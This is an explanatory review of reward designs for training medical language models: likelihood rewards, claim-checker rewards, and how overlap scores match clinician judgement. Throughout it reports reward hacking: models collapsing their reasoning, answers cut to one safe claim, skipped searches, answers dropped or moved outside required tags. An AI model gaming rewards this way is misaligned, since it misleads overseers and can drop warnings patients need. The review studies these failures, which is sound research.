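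RLPR is a partial exception because it never trains the model on the reference directly. Two answers that follow identical reasoning get the same reward even if only one contains a warning, so any pressure towards brevity must come through the reasoning. But RLPR also reinforces wrong answers that follow good reasoning. Yu and colleagues report that answers with high rewards are usually close in meaning to the reference, presumably because reasoning that makes the reference probable also tends to lead the model to a similar answer.

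### When the answer does count

Conditional Expectation Reward, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in March 2026, does depend on the answer the model wrote. It asks how probable the reference is after the kinds of reasoning that would also produce that answer. The program takes M chains of thought for the same question and computes

R = Σ Aⱼ Pⱼ ÷ Σ Aⱼ,

where Aⱼ is the probability of the model's answer after chain j and Pⱼ is the probability of the reference after the same chain. The result is a weighted average of the reference's probability, in which the chains most likely to lead to the model's answer count most.

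This can penalise a fuller answer. In an invented example, one chain considers only the choice of fluid and the other also considers potassium.

| | Probability after the fluid-only chain | Probability after the chain with potassium | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "IV NS" (the reference) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| "Give IV NS, check potassium before insulin" | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.12 |

The fuller answer earns less because it usually follows reasoning that makes the bare reference unlikely.

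One of Xiao and colleagues' examples seems to show the same effect. The question is whether quantum physics is deterministic, and the reference answer is "No". All 16 sampled answers amount to "No" and earn some reward, whereas exact match would credit only the bare "No". But the rewards tend to decrease down the list, and the last two answers explain why physics is probabilistic. Xiao and colleagues attribute the low scores to those answers having little overlap with the other chains of thought. That can't be the whole reason, since an average over a few chains need not be lower than an average over many. The chains that led to the explanations must also have made a bare "No" less probable.

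Xiao and colleagues prove that the expected value of their reward equals the model's probability of giving the exact reference. The reward spreads credit more smoothly than exact match, but the policy that maximizes it still repeats the reference word for word. On two general-knowledge and four mathematics tests, an 8B model trained with this reward averaged 52.3%, compared with 51.8% for a judge reward, 49.5% for exact match and 48.4% for VeriFree. None of these tests measured what the answers left out.

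### Short answers in mathematics

In February 2026, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues compared these rewards under the same conditions in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, on four datasets. MATH and DeepScaleR contain mathematics problems with short answers, with about 7,000 training problems in MATH and about 39,000 in DeepScaleR. NuminaProof contains about 50,000 mathematical proofs, and Alpaca contains about 50,000 general instructions, mostly with long answers.

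They used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other samples from each reward. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so tiny rewards stay tiny. For comparison, they trained some models with an exact-match reward and others by supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers without any reasoning.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the two short-answer datasets when the model always chose the most likely next token. Except for supervised fine-tuning, the trained models' figures are averages of two runs with 32 samples per question.

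| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 21.2 | 10.1 | 14.0 |
| Exact match | 42.7 | 55.9 | 28.6 | 38.3 |
| Probability | 44.2 | 56.5 | 31.8 | 38.7 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0 | 57.4 | 30.8 | 39.2 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 56.8 | 32.4 | 37.9 |
| Mean log-probability | 43.7 | 56.1 | 32.2 | 38.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 14.4 | 18.3 | 9.9 | 11.5 |

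The likelihood rewards did better than exact match in 14 of the 16 comparisons, though mostly by a point or two. Both log-probability versions scored slightly lower than exact match with Qwen on DeepScaleR, although Kwiatkowski and colleagues say that all the likelihood rewards beat it. They also tested JEPO with four samples per question and found no strong difference between it and the simpler log-probability reward.

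The choice of reward mattered much more when the team sampled answers at random according to the model's probabilities. Llama's success rate on MATH was then 41.4% with either exact match or probability, but 34.7% with log-probability. With Qwen on DeepScaleR, it was 38.6% with exact match, 36.8% with probability and 25.8% with log-probability.

Perplexity showed the opposite pattern. An answer's perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean log-probability of its tokens, so a perplexity of 2 means the model gave the reference's tokens a typical probability of one half. Llama's perplexity on MATH fell from 67.3 before training to 2.2 with the log-probability reward, 7.1 with the probability reward and 13.9 with the exact-match reward. Supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 2.6.

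The logarithm explains both results. Suppose a model has even odds of picking the right one of two diagnoses. If it puts nearly all its probability on one, the reference might get a probability of 0.98 half the time and 0.005 the other half. If it splits its probability equally, the reference always gets 0.5. The average probability is almost the same, 0.49 and 0.50, so a probability reward barely favors either strategy. The average log-probability is −2.7 for the first strategy and −0.7 for the second. Training on log-probability therefore discourages confident mistakes, but it leaves the model more likely to give a wrong answer when its answers are sampled at random.

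### Reasoning that shrank from 474 tokens to 9

Kwiatkowski and colleagues couldn't count exact matches on long answers, so they measured only how well each model predicted the reference answers. The table shows the results for proofs. The lengths are for the chain of thought and include formatting, so a chain with no reasoning has a length of 5 tokens.

| Training | Llama: perplexity | Llama: reasoning tokens | Qwen: perplexity | Qwen: reasoning tokens |
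|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474.0 | 3.27 | 225.6 |
| Probability | 3.62 | 469.6 | 3.27 | 225.2 |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 | 9.1 | 2.78 | 10.0 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9.1 | 2.77 | 5.3 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34.1 | 2.78 | 14.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 3.04 | 5.0 | 2.77 | 5.0 |

The probability reward had almost no effect, as expected when the probability of a 200-token reference is close to zero. The log-probability reward worked as well as supervised fine-tuning, but the models had nearly stopped reasoning. With so little reasoning left to reinforce, most of the update came from its supervised part, so the method effectively became supervised fine-tuning with more computation.

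Results on Alpaca were similar. Log-probability training cut Llama's reasoning from 134 tokens to 14 and Qwen's from 84 to 17, again with almost the same perplexity as supervised fine-tuning. The probability reward was less predictable. It cut Qwen's reasoning to 17 tokens and improved its perplexity slightly, from 4.04 to 3.66, but worsened Llama's from 3.85 to 4.84. Some of Alpaca's answers are probably short enough that the reward doesn't vanish.

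The reasoning shrank in these experiments. Kwiatkowski and colleagues don't report the length of the final answers, but the supervised part would have trained the models to write answers as long as the references. The result is therefore quite different from that of the Jaccard reward, under which the output itself dropped to seven tokens. The experiments also used proofs and general instructions, and no medical datasets.

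If the same thing happened to a medical model, it might still lose something, because its chain of thought is where it would compare possible diagnoses or identify a drug as unsafe for the patient. It is unknown whether long medical references would have the same effect, or whether the answers would get worse.

### Explanations and failed remedies

Kwiatkowski and colleagues say they have no complete explanation. Their best evidence concerns the start of training. For 100 questions from each dataset they examined, they had the untrained model write 1,000 chains of thought, and found that within a single question, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference. For Llama on the proofs, this pattern disappeared when they pooled all the questions, but RLOO and GRPO compare only answers to the same question, so the pattern within questions is what affects training.

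The untrained model also predicted the reference answer better when the answer directly followed the question than when a chain of thought came between them. Early in training, the easiest way to raise the reward was therefore to write less reasoning.

This fits the short mathematics answers too, where reasoning under log-probability rewards first got shorter and then recovered. On those problems the model eventually needs to work things out, so good reasoning pays. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest two reasons why it didn't recover on long answers:

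- Long chains may simply take longer to train, because it is harder to tell which of several hundred tokens helped. But this doesn't explain why reasoning shortened with log-probability and not with probability on the mathematics problems. It would also lead one to expect that forcing the model to keep reasoning would help.
- A long answer may give the model room to reason internally as it writes, without a separate chain of thought. A three-digit answer leaves little room for that.

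They tried three ways to preserve the model's reasoning. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model preserved it, but made the reference answer less probable than it was without the penalty. A penalty for each token short of a minimum length of 100, 150, 300 or 500 tokens also preserved it. They set this penalty to roughly cancel out what the model gained by shortening its reasoning.

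The third remedy was a warm start. The team had the model write chains of thought, then fine-tuned it to produce the reference answers after them, without training it on the chains themselves. After reinforcement learning from this starting point, the model wrote 100 to 200 tokens of reasoning instead of about 5, but it predicted the reference answers no better than a model trained with supervised fine-tuning.

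Tang and colleagues got a more favourable result with JEPO: on long proofs, models trained with it eventually predicted the references better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that Tang's team trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Tang's main experiments also used larger models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Reasoning may therefore help with long answers if training lasts long enough. But both teams judged success by the probability of the reference, so neither team showed that a model wrote better proofs.

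### Health questions in multiple-choice tests

The medical evidence for these rewards is indirect. Zhou and colleagues used VeriFree to train three Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, then tested them on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two large multiple-choice tests with health or medicine categories. For comparison, they also trained the same models with rewards from a 1.5B judge model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

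| Model and test category | Before training | Judge reward | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, MMLU-Pro health | 33.5 | 41.2 | 39.7 |
| 4B, MMLU-Pro health | 43.6 | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| 8B, MMLU-Pro health | 60.4 | 64.9 | 64.3 |
| 1.7B, SuperGPQA medicine | 18.6 | 23.9 | 24.7 |
| 4B, SuperGPQA medicine | 23.6 | 35.5 | 34.5 |
| 8B, SuperGPQA medicine | 34.0 | 39.5 | 39.1 |

VeriFree improved every score. Across all subjects it beat the judge reward in five of the six comparisons, but in the health categories it scored lower in five of six, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Most of those gaps are small and may be due to chance. If the difference is real, one reason may be that medical answers often have several correct wordings, while VeriFree rewards only one. When Zhou and colleagues added other correct wordings to a mathematics dataset, results improved slightly.

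The rival method's judge reward also depended on length. It subtracted up to 0.5 when the model's answer was longer or shorter than the reference, which directly pushed the model to match the reference's length.

Reasoning didn't collapse in these runs. The 8B model's average response on MMLU-Pro grew from 613 to 776 tokens, and the smaller models' responses also got longer. Because the references were very short, this result agrees with the recovery that Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw on mathematics problems.

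Yu and colleagues' main results report MMLU-Pro only as an overall score on 1,000 sampled questions. A 7B model reached 56.0% with RLPR and 53.8% with VeriFree. A multiple-choice score can show that a model picks the right treatment, but it can't show whether the model would leave a warning out of a written answer, because each answer is only a letter.

### A clinical experiment on hospital deaths

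*Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a gain in log-probability as part of a reward for predicting whether a patient would die in hospital. The predictions were based on the first 24 hours of the patient's record in MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital stays.

In this system, a model called the Solver makes a prediction, and a second model called the Proposer writes a note giving reasons to doubt it, such as a possible reversible cause for an abnormal blood test. The Solver then predicts again. Only the Proposer is trained, so the reward measures how far its note moves the Solver's prediction towards the correct answer.

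This part of the reward is log p₁ − log p₀, limited to the range from −2 to 2, where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities the Solver gave the true outcome before and after reading the note. In one of the paper's examples, the Solver lowered its estimate of the risk of death from 0.85 to 0.14 after reading a note. The patient survived, so the probability of the true outcome rose from 0.15 to 0.86, and this part of the reward was 1.75.

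A larger part of the reward depends on whether the final prediction is right. It adds 6 points for correcting a wrong prediction and 1.5 for keeping a correct one, and subtracts 8 for overturning a correct prediction and 2 for leaving a wrong one uncorrected. Small bonuses and penalties cover the format of the note.

Han and colleagues first trained the Proposer on 3,000 written examples, then used reinforcement learning on 512 patients. They tested the system on 10,471 cases. AUROC in the table is the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived.

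| Proposer | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | 0.700 | 0.305 |
| Trained on examples | 73.7% | 0.754 | 0.372 |
| Trained on examples, then by reinforcement learning | 84.2% | 0.755 | 0.372 |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by more than 10 points but hardly changed AUROC or F1. The system became no better at identifying which patients were at greater risk. It probably predicted survival more often, which is usually correct because most patients survive.

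If F1 refers to deaths, as is usual, the number of deaths the system predicted correctly can be roughly estimated from the published figures as F1 × errors ÷ (2 × (1 − F1)). This gives about 820 before reinforcement learning and 490 after it, so the trained system would have made about 1,400 fewer false alarms but missed about 330 more deaths.

The log-probability term may not be responsible, since the points for a correct prediction have more weight. But both terms give a missed death the same weight as a false alarm, so when most patients survive, a Proposer can earn more reward by making the Solver more optimistic in general. Retraining the Proposer without the log-probability term would show how much that term contributed.

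## Answers that shrank under a claim checker

Rewards based on fact-checking can shorten answers, as Jaccard rewards did. (Likelihood rewards shortened the reasoning.) In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) trained a medical search agent on consumer-health and biomedical questions, with extra reward for claims that the retrieved evidence supported. In one run, the average answer fell from 394 characters to 130, even though the reference answers were over 500 characters long.

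### How the reward works

The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO on 1,513 questions. It could search PubMed abstracts, clinical reference articles and textbooks, and each search returned five passages. A checker then split the answer into claims and used natural language inference (NLI) to label each one as supported by the passages, contradicted by them, or neutral.

The reward for an answer is

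R = B × (1 + C) + P.

- **B** is the base reward, 0.58 × exact match + 0.25 × token F1 + 0.17 × a length score. The length score is 0.5 for answers under 20 characters, rises to 1 at 80 characters and then stays there.
- **C** is the checker's average score over all claims. A supported claim counts as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a contradicted one as −1.5, each multiplied by the checker's confidence.
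- **P** is a penalty of −0.5 if the answer tags are missing and −0.3 if the answer is shorter than 50 characters. Ji and colleagues added it only after the answers had shrunk.

An answer with full support earns twice its base reward. Because support multiplies the base reward, a wrong answer should not earn much through good evidence, but the length score weakens this safeguard. An 80-character answer that shares no words with the reference still has a base reward of 0.17, which full support doubles.

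The team compared four checkers. The table gives the BERTScore of the trained models' answers, averaged over four test sets with 1,479 questions in total. The untrained model scored 0.538.

| Checker | What splits the answer into claims | What labels the claims | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-NLI | Sentence splitting | Log-probabilities from Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model | 0.599 |
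| MedNLI-Cls | Sentence splitting | A small classifier trained on clinical NLI examples | 0.600 |
| Hybrid | GPT-4o-mini | Log-probabilities from Meditron-3-8B | 0.565 |
| GPT-NLI | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, with a prompt that discourages neutral labels | 0.591 |

Unlike a likelihood reward, Likelihood-NLI uses a separate model's probabilities, and only to label claims.

### A checker that found almost everything neutral

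Likelihood-NLI labelled more than 97% of claims neutral, so C was close to 0 for every answer. The checker therefore contributed nothing to training, though token F1 and the length score still had an effect. Meditron does well on ordinary NLI tests, so this problem could not be predicted from its test accuracy.

Ji and colleagues looked for the causes by making one repair after another and measuring the support rate, the share of claims labelled as supported.

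| Setup | Support rate |
|---|---|
| Likelihood-NLI, original | 0% |
| Evidence limit raised from 256 to 768 tokens | 35.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini also splits the answer into claims | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini also labels the claims | 65.6–77.5% |
| MedNLI-Cls, no repairs | 54.0% |

The original limit had cut the evidence to one or two sentences, too little to support most claims. Splitting by sentence left several statements in one claim, but separating them added only 1.8 points. The remaining gap came mostly from the log-probabilities, which favoured the neutral label even when the evidence was complete and the statements were separated.

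The paper reports a support rate of 75.8% for the Hybrid checker, which doesn't fit with the third row, even though both combine the same claim splitting and labelling. According to the paper's limitations section, GPT-4o-mini was used to measure the support rates, so the 75.8% may be GPT-4o-mini's measurement of the trained model's answers rather than the Hybrid checker's.

The failed checker did little visible damage to the answers. The model trained with it had a BERTScore of 0.599, nearly equal to the best result, and Ji and colleagues found that agents trained with a failed checker still scored higher than agents that only searched. They attribute this to format, because automatic checking led the agents to tag 98.9% of their answers properly, compared with 58.6% for search alone. They conclude that reference metrics alone are not enough for medical search agents, since a high BERTScore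 coincided with a support rate of 0% during training.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the example supports it less strongly than it seems to. GPT-4o-mini rated 80.1% of the claims in the same model's answers as supported. The example shows that BERTScore failed to reveal a broken part of the reward, but it doesn't show that BERTScore gave high scores to unsupported answers.

### From 394 characters to 130

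GPT-NLI did give a usable signal, and the agent found a series of shortcuts. The team tried to close each one.

| Change to the training | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-NLI as the checker | Average answer length fell from 394 to 130 characters |
| Penalty for missing tags and very short answers | Length recovered to 216 characters, but 98% of samples contained no search |
| Bonus of 0.1 for searching | 96.6% of samples contained a search, but length fell to 141 characters |
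| Limits on searches, checks and turns, depending on the question's difficulty | 64.4% of answers were in Chinese |
| Instruction to respond in English | The Chinese answers disappeared |

The starting length may be unreliable, because the paper also gives 394 characters as the length of a single example answer. Its training curves also differ slightly from its account. In the run without fixes, answers shortened at about step 60, searches fell at about step 110 and other languages appeared at about step 140. All three shortcuts could therefore develop without any of the fixes.

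One test question asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease. The agent trained with GPT-NLI replied in one sentence that it may not, but that the patient should avoid eating them. The checker found one claim and labelled it supported. The reply gave no reasons.

Ji and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to fewer claims producing fewer contradictions. But C is an average, so dropping a claim at random wouldn't change its expected value. To raise C by shortening answers, the model has to learn to keep the claims most likely to pass.

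An invented example shows how a shorter answer can get a higher reward. Suppose a long answer has a token F1 of 0.20 and makes four claims, three supported and one contradicted, all with full confidence. Its base reward is 0.22, C is 0.375 and the total is 0.30. A single supported claim of 80 characters with a token F1 of 0.10 has a base reward of 0.19, which the checker doubles to 0.38. Halving the overlap lowers the reward far less than the contradiction does.

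The same arithmetic can lead a model to drop a correct warning. If the fourth claim is a drug warning that the five passages don't mention, the checker labels it neutral, and the reward has no term for whether a patient needed it. With token F1 unchanged, the answer earns 0.38 with the warning and 0.43 without it.

Token F1 favored longer answers, because a reference of over 500 characters has many words to match. The length score gave no reason to write more than 80 characters, and exact match would almost never reward an answer when the reference was that long. The run with MedNLI-Cls had the same base reward, and its answer length stayed stable, so the checker is the most likely cause of the shortening. Someone who saw only the trained models' outputs could easily mistake this for the effect of a Jaccard reward, which measures word overlap.

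### Was the checker too strong?

Ji and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to the strength of the signal. They call a signal moderate if its support rate is below about 60% and strong if it is above 75%, and argue that training with a moderate signal produces a better model. MedNLI-Cls had a support rate of 54.0%, compared with 86.1% for GPT-NLI, and its BERTScore was slightly higher than GPT-NLI's.

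But a model that has learned to make one safe claim will have a high support rate, so the rate may be a result of the shortcut as much as its cause. The theory also failed to predict how a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, would behave. Its support rate with MedNLI-Cls was 85.3%, well into the strong range, yet the model didn't go through the same series of shortcuts. Ji and colleagues suggest that a smaller model can reach fewer of them.

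Their test of different weights for C also weakens the case for a moderate signal.

| Weight of the checker's score | BERTScore with MedNLI-Cls | BERTScore with GPT-NLI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.547 |
| 1 (used in the main runs) | 0.600 | 0.591 |
| 2 | 0.545 | 0.584 |

MedNLI-Cls did better only at the weight used in the main runs. Each configuration had only one training run, so its 0.009 advantage there could easily be chance. The large drop in answer length is less likely to be chance, though it also comes from one run.

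The outputs were typically 200 to 400 characters long, much shorter than the references, which lowers token F1 even when the missing text doesn't matter. The experiment shows that a claim checker can make answers terse. It doesn't show whether the terse answers were less safe, because no clinicians rated them and nobody counted missing warnings.

### Precision without coverage

The checker's score is a form of precision. It measures the share of an answer's claims that are supported and does not penalize omissions. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out that an answer with one correct fact is much easier to produce than an answer with fifty, yet both can have perfect precision. They saw part of this effect when they fine-tuned an 8B model on whichever of ten sampled answers had the highest precision. The average number of supported claims fell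 from 23.5 to 17.5.

Reinforcement learning on precision alone then raised that number to 30.0. But the answers became less relevant, and a GPT-4o judge preferred them to the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons. The answers didn't shrink, possibly because the reward divided the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. The added one prevents division by zero, but it also means that an answer with a single correct claim scores only 0.50, while one with ten correct claims scores 0.91. This can encourage padding, whereas the formula without the added one can encourage brevity.

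*Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports a similar conflict in a medical system trained with a rubric reward and a penalty for the share of claims that a search-based checker refutes or can't confirm. A fixed penalty reduced false claims but severely lowered the model's HealthBench score. The paper calls this "penalty-induced conservatism" and gives shorter outputs as an example, but doesn't report their length. The rubric rewarded useful content, so a reward for coverage isn't enough if the penalty outweighs it.

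To fix this, the team phased in the penalty only for answers that already did well on the rubric. It also merged claims with the same meaning so that repetition couldn't dilute the errors. The final model scored 65.1 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 without any fact-checking reward, while the share of refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45%.

Claim checking doesn't always reduce content. In *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the model had to give five ranked diagnoses for each heart patient, so it couldn't keep its score up by listing fewer. The reward combined support from the patient's record with similarity to the recorded diagnoses. For a 3B model, F1 on the top three diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5.

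In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) applied a stricter rule than Ji and colleagues to the same base model. The agent writes a summary of its evidence with citations, and a correct answer earns no credit if any claim in the summary lacks support from its own citation. The F1 between the agent's claims and those that physicians had listed was 82.6, compared with 58.7 for a version rewarded mainly for correct answers. An F1 of 82.6 means the summaries covered at least 70% of the physicians' claims on average, even though the rule would seem to favour summaries with very few claims. The agent also scored 13.2 points higher than the other version on HealthBench safety.

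The agent was first trained on 38,000 examples with well-supported summaries, which may have kept it from settling on one safe claim. According to the paper, its checker can miss an omitted caveat, so the higher safety score doesn't show that the reward itself detects omissions.

Rewarding only coverage instead encourages padding, as a recall-only overlap score does. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) therefore uses a weighted harmonic mean of coverage and precision.

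### Skipped searches and skipped reasoning

Some of the shortcuts in Ji and colleagues' runs also appear without a claim checker. A reward based only on the final answer gives no credit for the steps before it. In *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), a general question-answering system trained on such a reward skipped the search in 0.5% of cases at first and in all cases within 100 training steps. Its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.0% to 21.8%.

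Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* that a search agent rewarded with token F1 alone eventually stopped answering many questions. A missing answer and a wrong one both earned 0, so the agent lost nothing by not answering. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for a missing search and another 0.1 for a missing answer stabilised training. The 7B model's average exact-match accuracy rose from 39.1% to 42.9%, slightly above the 42.2% it reached with an exact-match reward.

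Reasoning can disappear in the same way on multiple-choice medical questions. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, describe a model that had to choose a treatment for itchy, watery eyes. Instead of reasoning, it wrote only that ketotifen eye drops were the most appropriate treatment, then gave the matching letter. Other responses put their reasoning outside the required tags. The reward depended on the chosen letter and the format, not on word overlap.

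Their reward starts at +1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. It then subtracts two penalties:

- **Revealing the answer too early.** A program compares the reasoning with phrases such as "the correct answer is", using vector similarity. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the reward falls by half of the similarity score.
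- **Writing outside the tags.** A fixed penalty, with a weight of 0.3, applies if too many words come before the reasoning section.

Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3B models on 1,000 exam questions and tested them on 200 questions from each of two datasets. In the table, "violation" means either of the two penalised behaviours.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA violations | MMLU-Pro health accuracy | MMLU-Pro health violations |
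|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, no penalties | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
| Llama, with penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen, untrained | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Qwen, no penalties | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
| Qwen, with penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

The penalties worked well for Qwen on both tests. For Llama, they roughly halved the violations on MedQA, the dataset used for training. But on the unfamiliar questions, the Llama model with penalties had the lowest accuracy and the most violations. Tarek and Beheshti attribute this to the broader knowledge those questions require.

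The violation rate uses the same detection rules as the penalties, so a model could lower it by avoiding the listed phrases without reasoning any better. Skipped reasoning seems to have been rare. When the team varied the detection thresholds, early answers made up at most 1% of responses without the penalties, while 13% had too much text before the tags.

In a survey, 15 people without clinical training compared responses from the penalised Llama model with those from the untrained one. They preferred the penalised model's response in 74 of 150 comparisons and the untrained model's in 25, and rated the rest as equally good or equally poor. The paper reports a preference "more than five times as often", but its counts give a ratio of about three to one. The questions were mainly about format, and the survey didn't include the model trained without penalties, so it can't show how much the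 penalties contributed.

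## Whether overlap scores agree with clinicians

In Ji and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with a failed claim checker still had a good BERTScore. Such a score is informative to the extent that people with medical training would prefer the same answers. Several studies have found fairly good agreement when the scores rank whole systems, or texts by writers of very different skill. GRPO compares one model's answers to the same question, and the evidence for that use is more limited and less encouraging.

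### Ranking 28 systems on patients' questions

*Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) compared automatic and human rankings of 28 systems. The 100 questions came from public health forums, where people had asked about a recent hospital stay. Each system received a question with an excerpt from a matching hospital record and had to answer in fewer than 75 words. Clinicians wrote reference answers of about the same length.

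Three medical students rated each of the 2,800 answers on whether it answered the question, used the record correctly and drew on general medical knowledge. The table shows how well the automatic rankings matched the students' ranking on whether the question was answered. Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The last column converts tau into the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order, ignoring ties.

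| Score | Text used as the reference | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Clinician's answer | 0.56 | 78% |
| ROUGE-1 | Clinician's answer | 0.44 | 72% |
| AlignScore (a test of factual consistency) | Clinician's answer | 0.39 | 70% |
| BLEU | Relevant sentences from the record, plus the question | −0.39 | 31% |

BLEU's negative correlation probably has more to do with the reference than with BLEU itself, since BERTScore's correlation also turned negative when the team compared answers with the record. Many of the answers that the students marked down rephrased the record, and so shared many words with it, without saying what the patient wanted to know. When the students judged the answers' use of the record instead, BLEU's tau against the same sentences was positive, at 0.31 to 0.44.

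These results support using overlap scores as a quick way to compare systems if clinicians write the references. They provide less evidence about omissions. An answer that covered only part of the question could get the label "partially", but nobody counted missing warnings or rated safety. The 75-word limit also removed much of the variation in length that distorts overlap scores elsewhere. Soni and Demner-Fushman recommend the scores for screening and want human experts to look for the errors and omissions that similarity scores miss.

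### Omissions in dental reports

Wu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD*, compared overlap with safety and omissions. Cone-beam computed tomography (CBCT) produces three-dimensional X-ray images of the teeth and jaws. The team trained a model to write reports on these scans and set aside 300 for testing. Novice, intermediate and senior radiologists also wrote reports, on their own and by editing the model's drafts. Expert radiologists and dental clinicians then judged the reports.

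| Human judgement | Rank correlation with BLEU and ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' order of preference | −0.53 to −0.56 |
| Clinicians' rating of usefulness | −0.48 to −0.49 |
| Clinicians' rating of safety | −0.45 to −0.48 |
| Clinicians' rating of factual consistency | −0.43 to −0.45 |
| Radiologists' order of preference | −0.34 to −0.39 |
| Omissions counted by radiologists | −0.45 to −0.48 |
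| Incorrect statements counted by radiologists | −0.32 to −0.36 |

The negative signs mean agreement, because a lower rank, rating or error count is better. Reports that shared more words with the reference tended to have fewer omissions, and the link was stronger for omissions than for incorrect statements.

This is the best evidence that overlap scores detect omissions, but the task makes omissions easier to detect. A dental report is supposed to list everything of note in the scan, so a report that leaves out a finding usually lacks words that the reference contains. A reference like "IV NS" doesn't mention a potassium check, so an answer that omits the check doesn't lose any overlap.

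The correlations are also moderate. If the data are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.47 means that in about two out of three random pairs of reports, the one with more overlap has fewer omissions. Wu and colleagues call BLEU and ROUGE-L useful stand-ins for preference and completeness in their results, but in their discussion they call the link with clinicians' ratings relatively weak.

In one comparison, the model's reports had higher overlap scores than the intermediate radiologists' reports, with 0.30 against 0.23 on BLEU-4 and 0.47 against 0.41 on ROUGE-L. Yet the expert radiologists found the model's reports less useful, rating them 2.91 against 2.42 on a scale where lower is better. Wu and colleagues suggest that stock phrases raised the model's overlap without making its reports correct about particular lesions.

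Editing the model's drafts more than doubled the novices' BLEU-4 scores and reduced their omissions, but incorrect statements became more common in some dental specialties and less common in others.

### Two doctors with very different scores

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models and doctors correct clinical notes, about half of which contain one planted medical error. They have to find the wrong sentence and rewrite it. The test uses ROUGE-1, BERTScore and BLEURT because some of the same researchers found in 2023 that all three correlated highly with human judgements of clinical text. Its results show that writing style can strongly affect these scores.

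| | Located the error, or recognised that there was none | ROUGE-1 of the corrections | BERTScore of the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 65.9% | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Doctor 2 | 66.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.6% | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Phi-3, a 7B model | 24.4% | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The two doctors located errors about equally well, but Doctor 2's corrections scored far higher. Doctor 1 wrote longer corrections, and Claude often added an explanation. Nobody graded the corrections for medical accuracy, so part of the gap between the doctors may reflect a difference in accuracy. In one note, Doctor 1 recommended an HPV test where the reference correction was an endoscopy. But medical mistakes probably don't explain why Claude scored below a model that located barely a third as many errors.

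One note describes a boy with an inherited disorder that leaves him with almost no antibodies. The reference correction is a 17-word sentence naming Bruton agammaglobulinemia, and the sentence with the planted error names a different immune disorder. Copying the wrong sentence unchanged gives a ROUGE-1 score of 0.86, because 15 of its 18 words also occur in the reference. "This is X-linked agammaglobulinemia" uses another name for the right disease and scores 0.19. Several models used that name but kept the rest of the original sentence, which would have scored 0.94. The score depends mostly on whether the correction keeps the original wording.

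### BERTScore on short Arabic answers

BERTScore should handle synonyms better because it compares vectors. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) tested it on answers of a few words from 18 models to 100 Arabic exam questions that had been rewritten without answer options. Two final-year medical students marked the 1,800 answers as correct or incorrect, except for 54 that matched the reference exactly and were automatically counted as correct. The students accepted extra information if it didn't contradict the reference.

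Across the 18 models, average BERTScore had a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with the share of answers that the students marked correct, and a rank correlation of 0.72. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, reached 0.98 on both. A correlation of 0.72 sounds high, but it leaves room for large mistakes:

| Model | BERTScore | Correct, according to the students | Correct, according to GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
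| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 61.2 | 50.0% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1 | 87.5% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 14.5% | 7% |
| Meditron-3-70B | 53.3 | 51.0% | 27% |

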